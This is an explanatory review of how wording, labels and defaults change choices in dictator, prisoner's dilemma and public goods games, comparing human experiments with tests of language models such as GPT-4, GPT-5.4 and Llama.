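# How wording, labels and presentation change language models' choices in economic games

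## The games, and what counts as a mere change of wording

An economic game is a decision problem with fixed rules and stated payoffs, usually small sums of money. Experimental economists have used such games for decades to study generosity and cooperation in people. They reason that a player who gives up money so that a stranger gets some must care at least a little about what the stranger gets. Since about 2023, researchers have given the same games to large language models. Many of them want to know whether a model has social preferences, meaning a lasting tendency to give weight to other players' payoffs when it chooses.

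A language model receives a game only as text, and the same rules and payoffs can be described in many ways. Each description is a frame, and a framing effect is a change in choices that follows a change in description while the actions and payoffs stay the same. If framing effects are small, a model's choices probably reflect something fairly stable about the model, but if they are large, a finding such as "this model gives away half" may hold for one experimenter's wording and not for another's.

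### Three games

In the dictator game one player, the dictator, alone decides how to split a sum of money with a second player, who cannot respond. Say the sum is $10. A dictator who gives $3 ends with $7 and the recipient ends with $3. Keeping everything would earn the dictator the most, so any gift above zero counts as generous. The recipient has no move to make, which rules out fear of retaliation as a motive. (In the related ultimatum game the recipient can reject the split and leave both players with nothing, so a selfish player may also have reason to make a decent offer.)

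The prisoner's dilemma has two players who choose at the same time, each either cooperating or defecting. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, used the following payoffs, with your points first and the other player's second:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting earns more in both cases, yet two players who both defect get 1 point each, while two who cooperate get 3. The numbers can vary as long as their order holds. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, write this condition as T > R > P > S: the temptation to defect (here 5) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation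 (3), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (1), which exceeds the "sucker's payoff" of a lone cooperator (0). Cooperating is weaker evidence of generosity than giving in the dictator game, at least when the same two players meet repeatedly, because a selfish player may cooperate to keep the other one cooperating in later rounds.

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the version that Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, gave to their human subjects, three players each hold 20 units of money and put any whole number of them into a common account. The experimenter multiplies the account by 1.5 and divides it equally, whoever paid in. Each player thus earns

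20 − own contribution + ½ × (sum of all three contributions).

Each unit contributed returns only ½ to the player who contributes it, so a selfish player contributes nothing, but it returns 1½ to the group as a whole. If all three players contribute everything, each earns 30, and if nobody contributes, each earns 20. If two contribute everything and the third contributes nothing, the third earns 40 and the other two earn 20 each. The more a player contributes, the more cooperative the choice.

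### How a language model plays

To make a model play a game, a researcher sends it a prompt, which normally has two parts. The system prompt holds standing instructions, such as those a company writes once for its chatbot, and the user prompt holds the message the model must answer. Prompts for the dictator game can be very short. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the system prompt has two sentences, which make the model a decision maker and pair it with another player. The user prompt asks it to divide $100 and to output a single whole number, the amount for the other player. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) used "Standard allocation experiment." as the whole system prompt of their plainest version, so even that version reveals that this is an experiment. Some researchers ask for only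 the answer, others ask the model to reason step by step first, and Dong and colleagues did both.

Human subjects in a laboratory usually keep the money they win, but the model's $10 is only a number in the prompt. In a repeated game, the model also has no record of earlier rounds unless the researcher includes the history in each new prompt.

The same prompt can yield different answers on different runs, so one answer is not enough. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters as the model picks each next piece of text. Near 0 the model almost always picks the likeliest continuation, and at 1 it draws from its unaltered probabilities. Dong and colleagues sampled at 1 and Ye and colleagues at 0.3. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral wordings of the user prompt by hand for the dictator games in *Benevolent Dictators?* and ran each ten times at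 temperature 1, for up to 100 answers per model and condition. A hundred runs of one model are draws from the single probability distribution it produces for that prompt, so they are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people with different personalities.

Finally, researchers have to turn the answers into data. Einwiller and colleagues let each model answer freely and then had the same model reduce its answer to an amount kept and an amount given. Dong and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, and found no errors in the 280 readings they checked by hand. Researchers also need a rule for answers that yield no choice, and that rule can bias a comparison of frames. Einwiller and colleagues dropped refusals, so if one wording provoked more refusals than another, the averages would cover differently selected sets of answers. Ye and colleagues retried once and recorded a defection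 if that failed, so a frame that produced more garbled output would look less cooperative. Nothing suggests that this happened on any scale, but readers need the failure rate for each frame to check. Dong and colleagues reported theirs, about one missing answer in ten thousand.

### Description invariance

Description invariance requires payoff-equivalent descriptions to produce the same choices. Two descriptions are payoff-equivalent if the same choices give every player the same payoffs under both. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) wrote that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They considered this principle so basic to theories of rational choice that economists mostly assumed it without stating it. In one of their examples, a patient told that 90 of 100 people survive an operation has the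 same information as one told that 10 of 100 die.

Two dictator games illustrate the requirement. The first reads, "You have $10 and the other player has nothing. Give the other player any amount." The second reads, "The other player has $10 and you have nothing. Take any amount." The verbs and starting positions differ, but the possible final splits are the same.

| Final split (you, other player) | Under the first description | Under the second description |
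|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | give $0 | take $10 |
| $7, $3 | give $3 | take $7 |
| $5, $5 | give $5 | take $5 |
| $0, $10 | give $10 | take $0 |

Giving g dollars and taking 10 − g dollars both leave the dictator with 10 − g and the other player with g. A dictator who cares only about who ends up with what, whether selfish or kind, has to make matching choices in the two games. Someone who gives $3 in the giving game and takes all $10 in the taking game has violated description invariance.

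The match depends on details that are easy to get wrong. If the second description capped the taking at $5, the splits that leave you with more than $5 would no longer be possible, and a change in behaviour would not show that wording mattered. A well-known 2007 experiment by the economist John List looks similar to the pair above, but it changed the set of choices. As Capraro and colleagues describe it, the dictator started with $10 and the recipient with $5, and the dictator could give up to $5. A second group of dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, which made a new split possible, $11 against $4. A shift in giving between the two groups therefore could not count as a breach of description invariance.

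For language models, Dong and colleagues put the requirement in a form convenient for experiments by splitting a prompt into x, everything that bears on the payoffs, and z, everything else about how the problem is presented. In an ultimatum game, x includes the stake, the possible offers and what happens after a rejection, while z includes whether the proposer is called "Participant 365" or "Player A". Because a model's answers are partly random, invariance means that two prompts with the same x should yield the same distribution of choices, even if z differs. Dong and colleagues argue that this matters to the person who relies on the model. If exactly one distribution of choices is best for that person for each x, a model whose distribution differs between two prompts with the same x must fall short of the best under at least one of them, though the argument doesn't show which.

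### Three kinds of change

Studies of language models often use "framing" for quite different manipulations. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of AI safety risks built from game-theoretic scenarios, covers three in its section on framing effects: adding explicit payoff numbers to a realistic story, shuffling the order of the options, and removing the story to leave only the bare game. Shuffling the options keeps all the information, while the other two manipulations add or remove something that a sensible player might use. It helps to sort changes into pure re-description, added social information, and altered incentives or roles.

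Pure re-description changes only the wording, order or layout. Examples include the give-and-take pair above and a payoff table rewritten as sentences. Within this group, Dufwenberg and colleagues distinguish label framing, which changes only words, such as the name of the game, from valence framing, which also changes the starting point. In a public goods game, valence framing means that the money starts in the common account and players withdraw it, instead of starting with the players.

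Added social information describes the other player or the relationship between the two players. In Dong and colleagues' plainest ultimatum prompt, the other player is an anonymous participant in the experiment. In another version, the money is a research grant and the other player is a collaborator who was also involved in the work. The sums are identical, but many people believe that a collaborator, unlike a stranger, has earned a share, and someone who offers the collaborator more is being consistent. Dong and colleagues count such background as part of z. But they define x as whatever matters to the person judging the choice, so the collaborator belongs in x for a judge who cares about who deserves the money. Many cover stories, which put an unchanged payoff table in a setting such as a business meeting, carry this kind of social information.

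Changing the incentives or roles goes further, because it changes what the player stands to gain, may do, or is told to aim for. New payoff numbers are the obvious case. Einwiller and colleagues point out that even changing the amount or unit of the sum means the task is not exactly equivalent, since sharing $10 and sharing a fortune may call for different answers. Role changes are easier to overlook because a single word can make one. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* contains two prompts that differ only in whether the system prompt makes the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. A model that gives more under the "generous" prompt is following an instruction.

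Ye and colleagues use a coarser division that recurs in this literature. A representation-level change affects how given information is laid out, ordered or labelled, without adding to it. A design-level change affects what the player is told, such as its goal, its role or the rules. Pure re-description is representation-level, and the other two kinds are design-level. In one of their prompts, the instruction to maximise long-term payoff is a design choice, while printing it as a paragraph or a bulleted list is a matter of representation. They also count showing a player only the last three turns of a conversation as a representation-level change, but this withholds information, so on a strict reading it belongs with design.

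Separating changes in wording from other changes matters because only a response to a change in wording alone clearly violates invariance. A model that gives more to a friend than to a stranger, or obeys an instruction to be selfish, may be applying stable preferences to a new situation. If a study changes the verb, the recipient and the goal together, we can't tell which change shifted the model's choices.

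A player whose choices change when only the wording changes may still be consistent. Dufwenberg and colleagues imagine a dictator game over $1,000 that is called "the let's-split-a-grand game" in one session and "the German tipping game" in another. The rules are the same, and the recipient can do nothing in either. But a dictator who hates to disappoint people may take the name as a clue to what the recipient expects, and so give half in the first session and very little in the second, with the same motive both times. In the prisoner's dilemma, a name can also affect beliefs about what the other player will do, which matters to anyone who will cooperate only with cooperators. Capraro and colleagues go further and argue that people's preferences depend partly on the language itself. A framing effect therefore shows that choices do not depend on the payoffs alone, but judging whether the player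 is inconsistent also takes evidence about beliefs, which a record of choices does not contain.

### Two measures

For the dictator game, the measure is the share given, which is the recipient's final amount divided by the whole sum. The share is 30 per cent whether the dictator gives $3 out of $10 or takes $7 out of $10, so the two versions can be compared directly. For the public goods game, the measure is the share of a player's money that goes into the common account. An average share doesn't show how much a model's choices vary between runs. A model that splits evenly every time averages 50 per cent, as does one that gives everything on half its runs and nothing on the other half.

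For the prisoner's dilemma, the framing effect is the change in the cooperation rate, measured in percentage points. The cooperation rate is the share of choices that are cooperative. If the average rate is 60 per cent under one frame and 45 per cent under another, the framing effect is a drop of 15 percentage points. In relative terms the rate has fallen by a quarter, and a careless writer can confuse the two figures.

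Some of any such gap will be due to chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of cooperating under each of two frames, and a researcher runs a one-shot game 100 times under each. The two measured rates will differ by up to about 14 percentage points in 19 comparisons out of 20, even though the framing has no effect. With 30 runs per frame, this margin is about 25 points. Repeated games narrow the margin if a model's choices vary from round to round, because each run averages over several choices, but they narrow it much less if the model picks one action at the start and keeps to it. That is a good reason to count whole runs instead of single rounds, as Ye and colleagues do.

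## Giving, taking and stealing: the verb that describes the choice

With human players, describing a dictator game as taking instead of giving has sometimes changed what dictators do and sometimes made no difference. Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, list the studies on each side. In 2008 Swope and colleagues gave the whole sum to the recipient at the start and let the dictator take any amount. Their dictators were more generous than dictators in the ordinary giving game. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found the same kind of shift when the two players started with equal shares. Five later studies found no such difference. In one of them, Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012), in *Do people care about social context?*, ran three large experiments and found dictators insensitive to social framing in all three. They chose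 the dictator game because the recipient has no move, so a frame can't work by changing the dictator's guess about what the other player will do. (It could still change the dictator's guess about what the recipient expects.)

List's 2007 experiment added an option to take money, which changed the game and not just its wording. Capraro and colleagues report that about 70% of his dictators gave something when they could only give, with a peak at $2.50. When dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, that peak disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice. Only 20% took the dollar. Bardsley (2008) found a similar result. A player who ranks the final splits in a fixed order might move from giving $2.50 to taking $1, but has no reason to move from giving $2.50 to giving nothing, since both options were available in both versions. So List's result counts against the idea that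 people care only about outcomes.

Experimenters can also shift generosity without meaning to. *Mine, Ours or Yours?*, a working paper on a classroom dictator game, compares three standard sets of instructions. Students allocated an average of 52% to the receiver when the instructions led them to see the task as distributing money, and 35% when the instructions led them to see it as an act of generosity. These small differences in wording changed the students' sense of who was entitled to the money. This may partly explain why the give-and-take experiments disagree. "Take" suggests that the money belongs to someone else, and the rest of the instructions can strengthen or outweigh that suggestion.

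Results for public goods games are just as mixed. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) compares a version in which players contribute to the public good with one in which they withdraw from it. Players could withdraw no more than their own endowment, so the payoffs were identical in both versions. The withdrawal frame mattered because it changed how well punishment worked, and this effect depended mainly on whether players could contribute part of their endowment or only all or nothing.

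### Judgements of social appropriateness

Krupka and Weber have an explanation for why a frame might change a dictator's choice. They start from the idea that social norms apply to actions and not to outcomes, so people may find two actions differently acceptable even if both lead to the same split. In their model, a player's utility from an action a is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a).

Here π(a) is the money the action earns the player, and V is the value the player places on that money. N(a) is how appropriate people collectively judge the action to be, from −1 (inappropriate) to 1 (appropriate). The weight γ is how much the player cares about acting appropriately, with zero for someone who doesn't care at all.

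An example with invented numbers shows how a frame can affect a choice through N alone. A dictator values each dollar at 1, has γ = 3, and chooses between $10 for herself and an equal split.

| Action | Her money | Appropriateness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving game: give $0 | $10 | −0.6 | 8.2 |
| Giving game: give $5 | $5 | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| Taking game: take $10 | $10 | −0.9 | 7.3 |
| Taking game: take $5 | $5 | 0.9 | 7.7 |

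She keeps everything in the giving game and splits equally in the taking game. Her values and the appropriateness of an equal split are the same in both games. The only difference is that people think worse of taking everything than of giving nothing. In the experiments Krupka and Weber analysed, sharing equally was also always the most appropriate action, and differences in how people rated the other actions had an important influence on behaviour.

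Krupka and Weber measure norms separately from the choices they want to explain, because inferring the norms from those choices would make the account circular. They describe a game to people who won't play it and ask them to rate every available action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They reward respondents for matching each other's ratings, not for reporting their own opinions. The payoffs don't favour any particular rating, so respondents do best by looking for the answer they expect everyone to recognise, which is the shared norm. Krupka and Weber then use the ratings to predict the choices of a separate group.

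They estimate that people will give up roughly $5 to take a socially appropriate action instead of an inappropriate one, and that this amount is fairly constant across experiments. If that's right, choices can vary a great deal between frames while people's concern for acting appropriately stays much the same.

The model predicts a difference between giving and taking only where people rate the appropriateness of the matching actions differently, so the null results alone don't refute it. Testing the model against those results would require appropriateness ratings from the same populations.

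Researchers have begun to apply this kind of norm measurement to language models' decisions. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their* (2026), participants rate how appropriate choices are when made by either a person or a model. The ratings measure how people judge a model's choices, not what a model would choose.

### Six verbs for the same 50 cents

Changing "give" to "take" in an ordinary dictator game usually means rewriting several sentences. Capraro and Vanzo wanted to change only one word, so they used an all-or-nothing game in which the dictator chooses which of two participants gets 50 cents and the other gets nothing. In one version the options are "steal from the other participant" and "don't steal from the other participant". The other versions replace "steal" with "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost". The last three verbs describe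 the generous option, and their negations describe the selfish one.

Capraro and Vanzo recruited US participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of twelve conditions (the six verbs, each with the options in both orders). Participants had to say which option would earn the most for themselves and which would earn the most for the other person. The researchers dropped repeat entries and anyone who got either question wrong, which left 567 of 727 observations. Participants played for real money, and each was also the recipient of someone else's decision but didn't know this while choosing.

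Overall, 14.1% of participants gave the money away. The order of the options made no significant difference, but the verb did. Capraro and Vanzo report exact rates for the verbs with the highest and lowest rates, and their regression coefficients give approximate rates for the other four.

| Verb | Selfish option | Generous option | Share choosing the generous option |
|---|---|---|---|
| boost | don't boost | boost | 5.0% |
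| give | don't give | give | about 9% |
| donate | don't donate | donate | about 12% |
| demand | demand | don't demand | about 15% |
| take | take | don't take | about 15% |
| steal | steal | don't steal | 29.5% |

"Steal" produced significantly more generosity than every other verb, and "boost" produced significantly less than "demand", "take" and "steal". No other difference between verbs was statistically significant. Dictators were thus most generous when the selfish option had a negative name, while positive names for the generous option, such as "donate", did little or nothing to increase generosity.

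Capraro and Vanzo count the comparison of "give" with "take" as support for the studies that found no framing effect, but the support is weak. With about 94 people per verb, chance alone could produce a gap of up to roughly 9 percentage points, and the observed gap was about 6. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no effect to a fairly large one.

In a second study, 221 new participants made no choices but rated each verb's action and its negation on a five-point scale from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right". Capraro and Vanzo converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and subtracted the rating of the selfish option from that of the generous one. This moral gap was smallest for "boost" and grew through "give", "donate", "demand" and "take" to "steal". Generous choices became more common in the same order. In their regression, an increase of 1 in the moral gap multiplies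 the odds of a generous choice by about nine.

As further evidence, they compare the verbs two at a time and find that the moral gap predicts generosity with exactly the same levels of significance as the verbs themselves. This agreement is automatic, because in a comparison of two verbs the gap takes only two values, one for each verb, and so holds the same information as the verb. The similar size of the coefficients across the comparisons is stronger evidence, but there are only six verbs, and many of the estimates are very imprecise.

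The moral ratings also can't separate the verb's connotations from its effect on which option is an act. "Steal", "take" and "demand" make the selfish option an act and the generous option holding back, while "give", "donate" and "boost" do the opposite. People may judge harmful acts more harshly than failures to help. "Steal" also implies that the 50 cents already belong to the other participant, which is not stated in the instructions.

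Loaded descriptions of the options affect people in other games too. Capraro and colleagues describe an ultimatum game experiment in which players turned down offers more often when doing so was described as "rejecting the proposer's offer" than as "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another game, a player chose between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. Players more often chose the unequal division when it was called "more generous" and the equal one when it was called "more fair". Capraro and colleagues conclude that researchers still dispute the effect of the taking frame but generally agree that wording can change dictators' behaviour by bringing moral concerns to mind.

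### Language models as predictors of human choices

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested language models on payoff-equivalent giving and taking dictator games, or on Capraro and Vanzo's six verbs. Standard prompts use the giving frame. The prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, for example, asks for the amount "given" to the other player and describes the rest as the amount "you keep". The same paper's "generous" and "selfish" prompts apply the loaded word to the player, not the action. So nobody seems to know how much of the generosity measured in models depends on the word "give".

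One model, GPT-4, has responded to the six verbs, but it was predicting people's choices rather than making its own. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gave it the instructions of 108 dictator-game experiments and asked it to estimate how 1,000 people in the relevant country would choose. Predicting a choice is a different task from making it, so a selfish model could still predict generosity accurately. GPT-4 is also old by now, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

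GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most generosity, but its estimates were far too high. It predicted that 55% of people would choose not to steal and 36.8% would choose to boost, but the actual figures were 29.5% and 5.0%. It also failed to predict that "boost" produces less generosity than "donate", "demand", "take" and "steal". Capraro and Vanzo's study came out before GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, so the training data may have included the results, though predictions this inaccurate don't suggest that the model was reproducing them.

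GPT-4 also overestimated generosity in 94 standard dictator games, predicting that people would give 42.4% of the money on average when they gave 30.6%. It did predict that adding an option to take would reduce the share of people who gave anything, from 77.4% to 55.5%. But it predicted that people in the games with that option would still give money on average, when on average they took money from the recipient. The chatbots Bard and Bing Chat often misunderstood the task.

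### Extracting from a pool and contributing to a fund

In the closest experiment where current models make their own choices, they extract from a shared resource in one game and contribute to a shared fund in the other. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave both games to seven models: four versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B. In each game, the model is one of four group members, picks a whole number from 0 to 30, and plays once. The experiment studies defaults, which are numbers the prompt fills in for the model in advance, and the sentence that presents them.

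The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible answer, with and without a default. If a model gives the number 18 a probability of 10% without a default and 90% when 18 is the default, the pull of the default is 80 percentage points. The average pull depended heavily on the sentence (N stands for the pre-filled number).

| Sentence presenting the default | Extraction game | Contribution game |
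|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 53 points | 41 points |
| "The value N has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 70 points | 43 points |
| "A value of N is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 42 points | 15 points |
| "The system suggests N; choose your preferred number." | 70 points | 32 points |

Some models' choices shifted far more than these averages. When the extraction game's default was 18, Llama 3.3 chose 18 with near certainty under three of the sentences and almost never under the one that ends "select whatever number you prefer". When the default was 26, GPT-5.4 chose it with a probability of 27% under the first sentence and 88% under the second. The experimenters included 26 because it matches no strategic or moral benchmark.

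The payoffs are the same under all four sentences, so these shifts violate description invariance, but the sentences don't all carry the same information. "The system suggests" adds a recommendation, which a sensible player might give some weight. The first two sentences are closer to pure rewordings of each other, since in both the number is already filled in and the model may change it. Even between those two, the average pull in the extraction game differed by 17 points.

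Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than which model makes the choice. That seems too strong, because the models differed widely in how much the wording affected their choices. Gemma 4 ignored the default in the contribution game with every sentence tested, while GPT-5.4 mini largely followed it in both games, also with every sentence. The study also covers only models whose answer probabilities are available, which excludes Claude and Gemini, and the experimenters turned off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT models.

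Under the first sentence, GPT-5.4's average pull was 63 points in the extraction game and 4 in the contribution game, while Llama 3.3's was 35 and about 96, respectively. These differences between the games may not come from taking versus giving, because the games also have different payoffs. In the extraction game, each token a player extracts earns 2.3 − 0.025X, where X is the group's total extraction. The group earns the most if everyone extracts about 11.5 tokens, but each player can earn more by extracting more than that, and self-interested players end up at about 18.4 tokens each.

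The contribution game works differently. Under the rules in the prompt, each player starts with 50 units in a private account. If the group contributes at least 60 in total, everyone keeps their whole private account, and otherwise everyone keeps only 10% of it. (The paper's main text describes a different rule, in which players lose their contributions if the group falls short, but the models saw the prompt.) If the private account means what is left after contributing, and the other three players contribute 45 between them, a purely selfish player would add the missing 15, because doing so leaves them with 35 instead of the 5 they would keep by adding nothing.

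Someone with stable preferences could therefore behave differently in the two games. Montero-Porras and colleagues acknowledge that no single feature explains the differences between the games, because they vary in the direction of the action, the shape of the payoffs and the motive involved. To isolate the effect of the verb, an experiment would keep the payoff function the same and describe the same choice as extracting tokens from the pool in one version and leaving them there in the other.

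They also compare the models with people who played the extraction game in an earlier experiment. A cooperative default of 11 tokens lowered average extraction by 1.5 tokens among people in their first round and by 5.5 among the models. A selfish default of 23 raised it by 5.4 among people and by 3.3 among the models.

### A vote on survival, described in two ways

Wang and Zhang tested many more models, 82 from 11 families, in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026). They gave each model two prompts that they describe as logically equivalent. Both ask the model to imagine that every living human must choose A or B. The first prompt tells the model that it will survive if it chooses A, but die if it chooses B and less than half of all people choose B. The second says that if more than half choose A, those who chose B will die, and that if more than half choose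 B, everyone will survive. Each model answered each prompt 20 times.

Models chose B in 4.3% of trials under the first prompt and in 68.8% under the second, a framing effect of 64.5 percentage points. Model families differed widely.

| Model family | Chose B, first prompt | Chose B, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 9% | 71% |
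| Gemini | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 35% |

Answers that named neither option are counted here as not choosing B, which understates the effect for some model families. Every usable answer from the Claude models was A under the first prompt and B under the second. Their other answers, 70 of 280 under the first prompt and 80 of 280 under the second, were refusals or otherwise unusable.

The prompts are equivalent only if the reader fills in what each leaves out. The first omits that people who chose B survive if B wins the vote. The second omits that people who chose A survive if A wins, whereas the first explicitly includes the fact that choosing A is safe. Wang and Zhang fill these gaps in the table they use to show equivalence, and most people would probably fill them the same way. Still, the prompts differ in the facts they include as well as in wording, so the 64.5 points can't all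 be attributed to wording.

Beliefs about what other people will do also matter here, which they mostly don't in the dictator game. Under either prompt, choosing A always keeps you alive, so nobody dies if everyone chooses A. Choosing B can help only by saving other people who choose B. Wang and Zhang call the second prompt cooperative, but a model might choose B under it because the prompt mentions a majority for B, which makes that outcome seem more likely. A player could therefore answer the two prompts differently while caring equally about others in both.

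The 3,280 answers also provide less evidence than 3,280 independent answers would. Wang and Zhang used a temperature of 0.1, at which a model tends to repeat itself, so 20 answers from one model tell us little more than a few would. The rise in the share choosing B in all 11 model families is better evidence, although DeepSeek's rise was small enough to be due to chance.

Wang and Zhang also split the answers by whether the model produced visible reasoning before answering. Between the first prompt and the second, the share choosing B rose from 5.4% to 81.1% without visible reasoning and from 0.3% to 25.4% with it. Reasoning may help a model notice that A is safe under both prompts. However, they present this comparison as exploratory, and the two groups of answers may differ in other ways, such as which models produced them.

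## Names for the game and for the players

Experimenters can also change only the name of the game, without changing how they describe the options. In the best-known human experiment of this kind, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play the same prisoner's dilemma under the name "Community Game" or "Wall Street Game".

### One dilemma, two names

The researchers studied 48 Stanford undergraduates, who played seven rounds with the same partner, and a group of Israeli pilots, who played in Hebrew. They split each group in two and told each half a different name for the game. They also asked people who knew the players (the pilots' instructors and the assistants who lived in the students' dormitories) to predict whether each player would cooperate in the first round.

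The students cooperated 34.6 percentage points more often in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game, according to the literature review in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). A blogger's summary of the experiment, *Paper* (2012), reports a first-round gap of 30 to 40 points or more in both groups. Cooperation later fell under both names but stayed higher in the Community Game.

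Players whose reputations led the raters to expect cooperation were no more likely to cooperate than the others, although with so few players the study could have missed a modest link. The raters also underestimated the effect of the game's name. When asked to predict again for the other name, they changed their predictions by only 15 to 20 points, about half the real effect.

Later experiments with similar names found smaller effects or none. Ellingsen and colleagues again found more cooperation under the community name, as did Columbus and colleagues. Brandts and Schwieren found almost no difference, and de Haan and van Veldhuizen found slightly less cooperation under that name.

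| Experiment | Game | Community name compared with | Players | Difference for "Community" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues, 2004 | Prisoner's dilemma, 7 rounds | Wall Street | 48 | +34.6 points |
| Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012 | Prisoner's dilemma, 1 round | Stock Market | 448 | +18.5 points |
| Columbus and colleagues, 2020 | Prisoner's dilemma, 1 round | Stock Exchange | 204 | +10.7 points |
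| Brandts and Schwieren, 2009 | Public goods, 1 round | Stock Exchange | 93 | −0.5 points |
| De Haan and van Veldhuizen, 2015 | Prisoner's dilemma, 1 round | Banker | 52 | −8.9 points |

The two most extreme results come from the two smallest samples. With about 25 people per name, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly 30 points in a single round, so the reversal in the last row is weak evidence against an effect. The two larger experiments suggest that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is about 10 to 20 points higher under the "Community" name than under "Wall Street". None of the five comparisons includes an unnamed game, so they can't show whether "Community" raises cooperation or "Wall Street" lowers it.

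### Expectations or wants

A name could change what a player expects the other to do, or it could change what the player wants. Take the payoffs from the first section (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects) and a player who dislikes exploiting a cooperator. Say that doing so costs her g points' worth of satisfaction, and that she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 3p to her, and defecting is worth (5 − g)p + (1 − p). She cooperates if

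(g − 1)p > 1.

With g = 3, she cooperates whenever p is above one half. A friendly name that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 makes her switch to cooperation, although her preferences haven't changed. A name that raises g from 2 to 3 while p stays at 0.6 also makes her switch, and an observer who sees only her choice can't tell which of the two changed. The expectations account works only if at least some players are like her, because a purely selfish player, with g = 0, always defects.

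Experimenters can test the two accounts by having the players move one after the other. The second player then knows what the first did, so for her p is either 0 or 1. The name should still affect her reply if it changes what she wants, but not if it changes only what she expects. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, found that the gap between the two names disappeared when play was sequential, and also when only one of the two players controlled her own action. They conclude that names work as coordination devices. Two players with g = 3 each do best by matching the other's action, and the name helps them make the same guess.

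Dreber and colleagues' null results in dictator games fit this account, because a dictator doesn't have to predict another player's move. But the account can't explain every effect of wording, since Capraro and Vanzo found that the word "steal" made dictators more generous. A title at the top of the instructions is probably a much weaker moral signal than an option called stealing.

A name also doesn't always shift expectations in the same direction. In the repeated sequential game of *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more when the game was called the Wall Street Game. That difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players believed about each other. This suggests that the name worked through beliefs, but it is weaker evidence than a game in which players don't have to guess what others will do, because people who want to contribute may also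 report more optimistic beliefs about others.

The experiment in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* is harder to explain with either account. Its 188 participants in Zurich played public goods games in groups of four, with the game named Community, Wall Street, Environment or just "Game". Before the main game, they stated how much of their 20 points they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, so their choices didn't depend on what they expected the others to do. On this measure, people in the Wall Street condition were slightly more generous than those in the Community condition, and the two groups showed no difference on a separate test of social preferences.

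The participants then played ten rounds in changing groups. Contributions and stated expectations started at similar levels under all four names. Over the ten rounds, people contributed an average of 11.2 points under "Community", 8.3 under "Game" and 7.4 under "Wall Street". Expectations came to differ in the same order, but by then players had seen what others contributed, so the expectations may have followed the behaviour. The effect came mostly from people who had scored as prosocial beforehand. In the last round, they still contributed 67% of their points under "Community", against 29% under "Wall Street". The researchers suggest that the friendly name led these people to act on preferences they already had. But each name had only two sessions, and players mixed within each session, so one unusually cooperative session could account for much of the gap.

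### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as partners, allies and competitors

Among early tests of language models, the one most similar to these experiments used longer descriptions as well as different labels. In *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (2024), Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels presented alter_ego, a software package that runs economic experiments with language models and can pair them with people. To demonstrate it, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a prisoner's dilemma in 2023. Both models are now old, so the results are of historical interest.

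Mutual cooperation paid each player 20 cents and mutual defection paid each 8 cents, while a lone defector earned 28 cents and the other player nothing. One model instance moved first, and the second instance's prompt included the first's choice. Each pair played ten rounds, and the experimenters told both instances this number in advance. They ran 200 pairs for each model and frame at a temperature of 1. They also told each model that its partner was another artificial intelligence and asked it to answer only "OPTION 1" or "OPTION 2".

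| Frame | Relationship between the players | If both choose option 1 | If both choose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "you are together with another participant" | They earn 20 cents each | They earn 8 cents each |
| Joint enemy | They "have a joint enemy" | They "successfully deter the enemy" | "The enemy prevails" |
| Competition | "You are competing against another participant" in a market | They "successfully exploit customers" and share a monopoly profit | They compete and only recover their costs |

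Engel and David Rand had already used the same frames and payoffs with people in a 2014 experiment. The table shows the cooperation rates, averaged over ten rounds for the models and taken from a single round for people.

| Frame | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.0% | 99.5% | 74.3% |
| Joint enemy | 86.0% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Competition | 76.6% | 41.2% | 57.3% |

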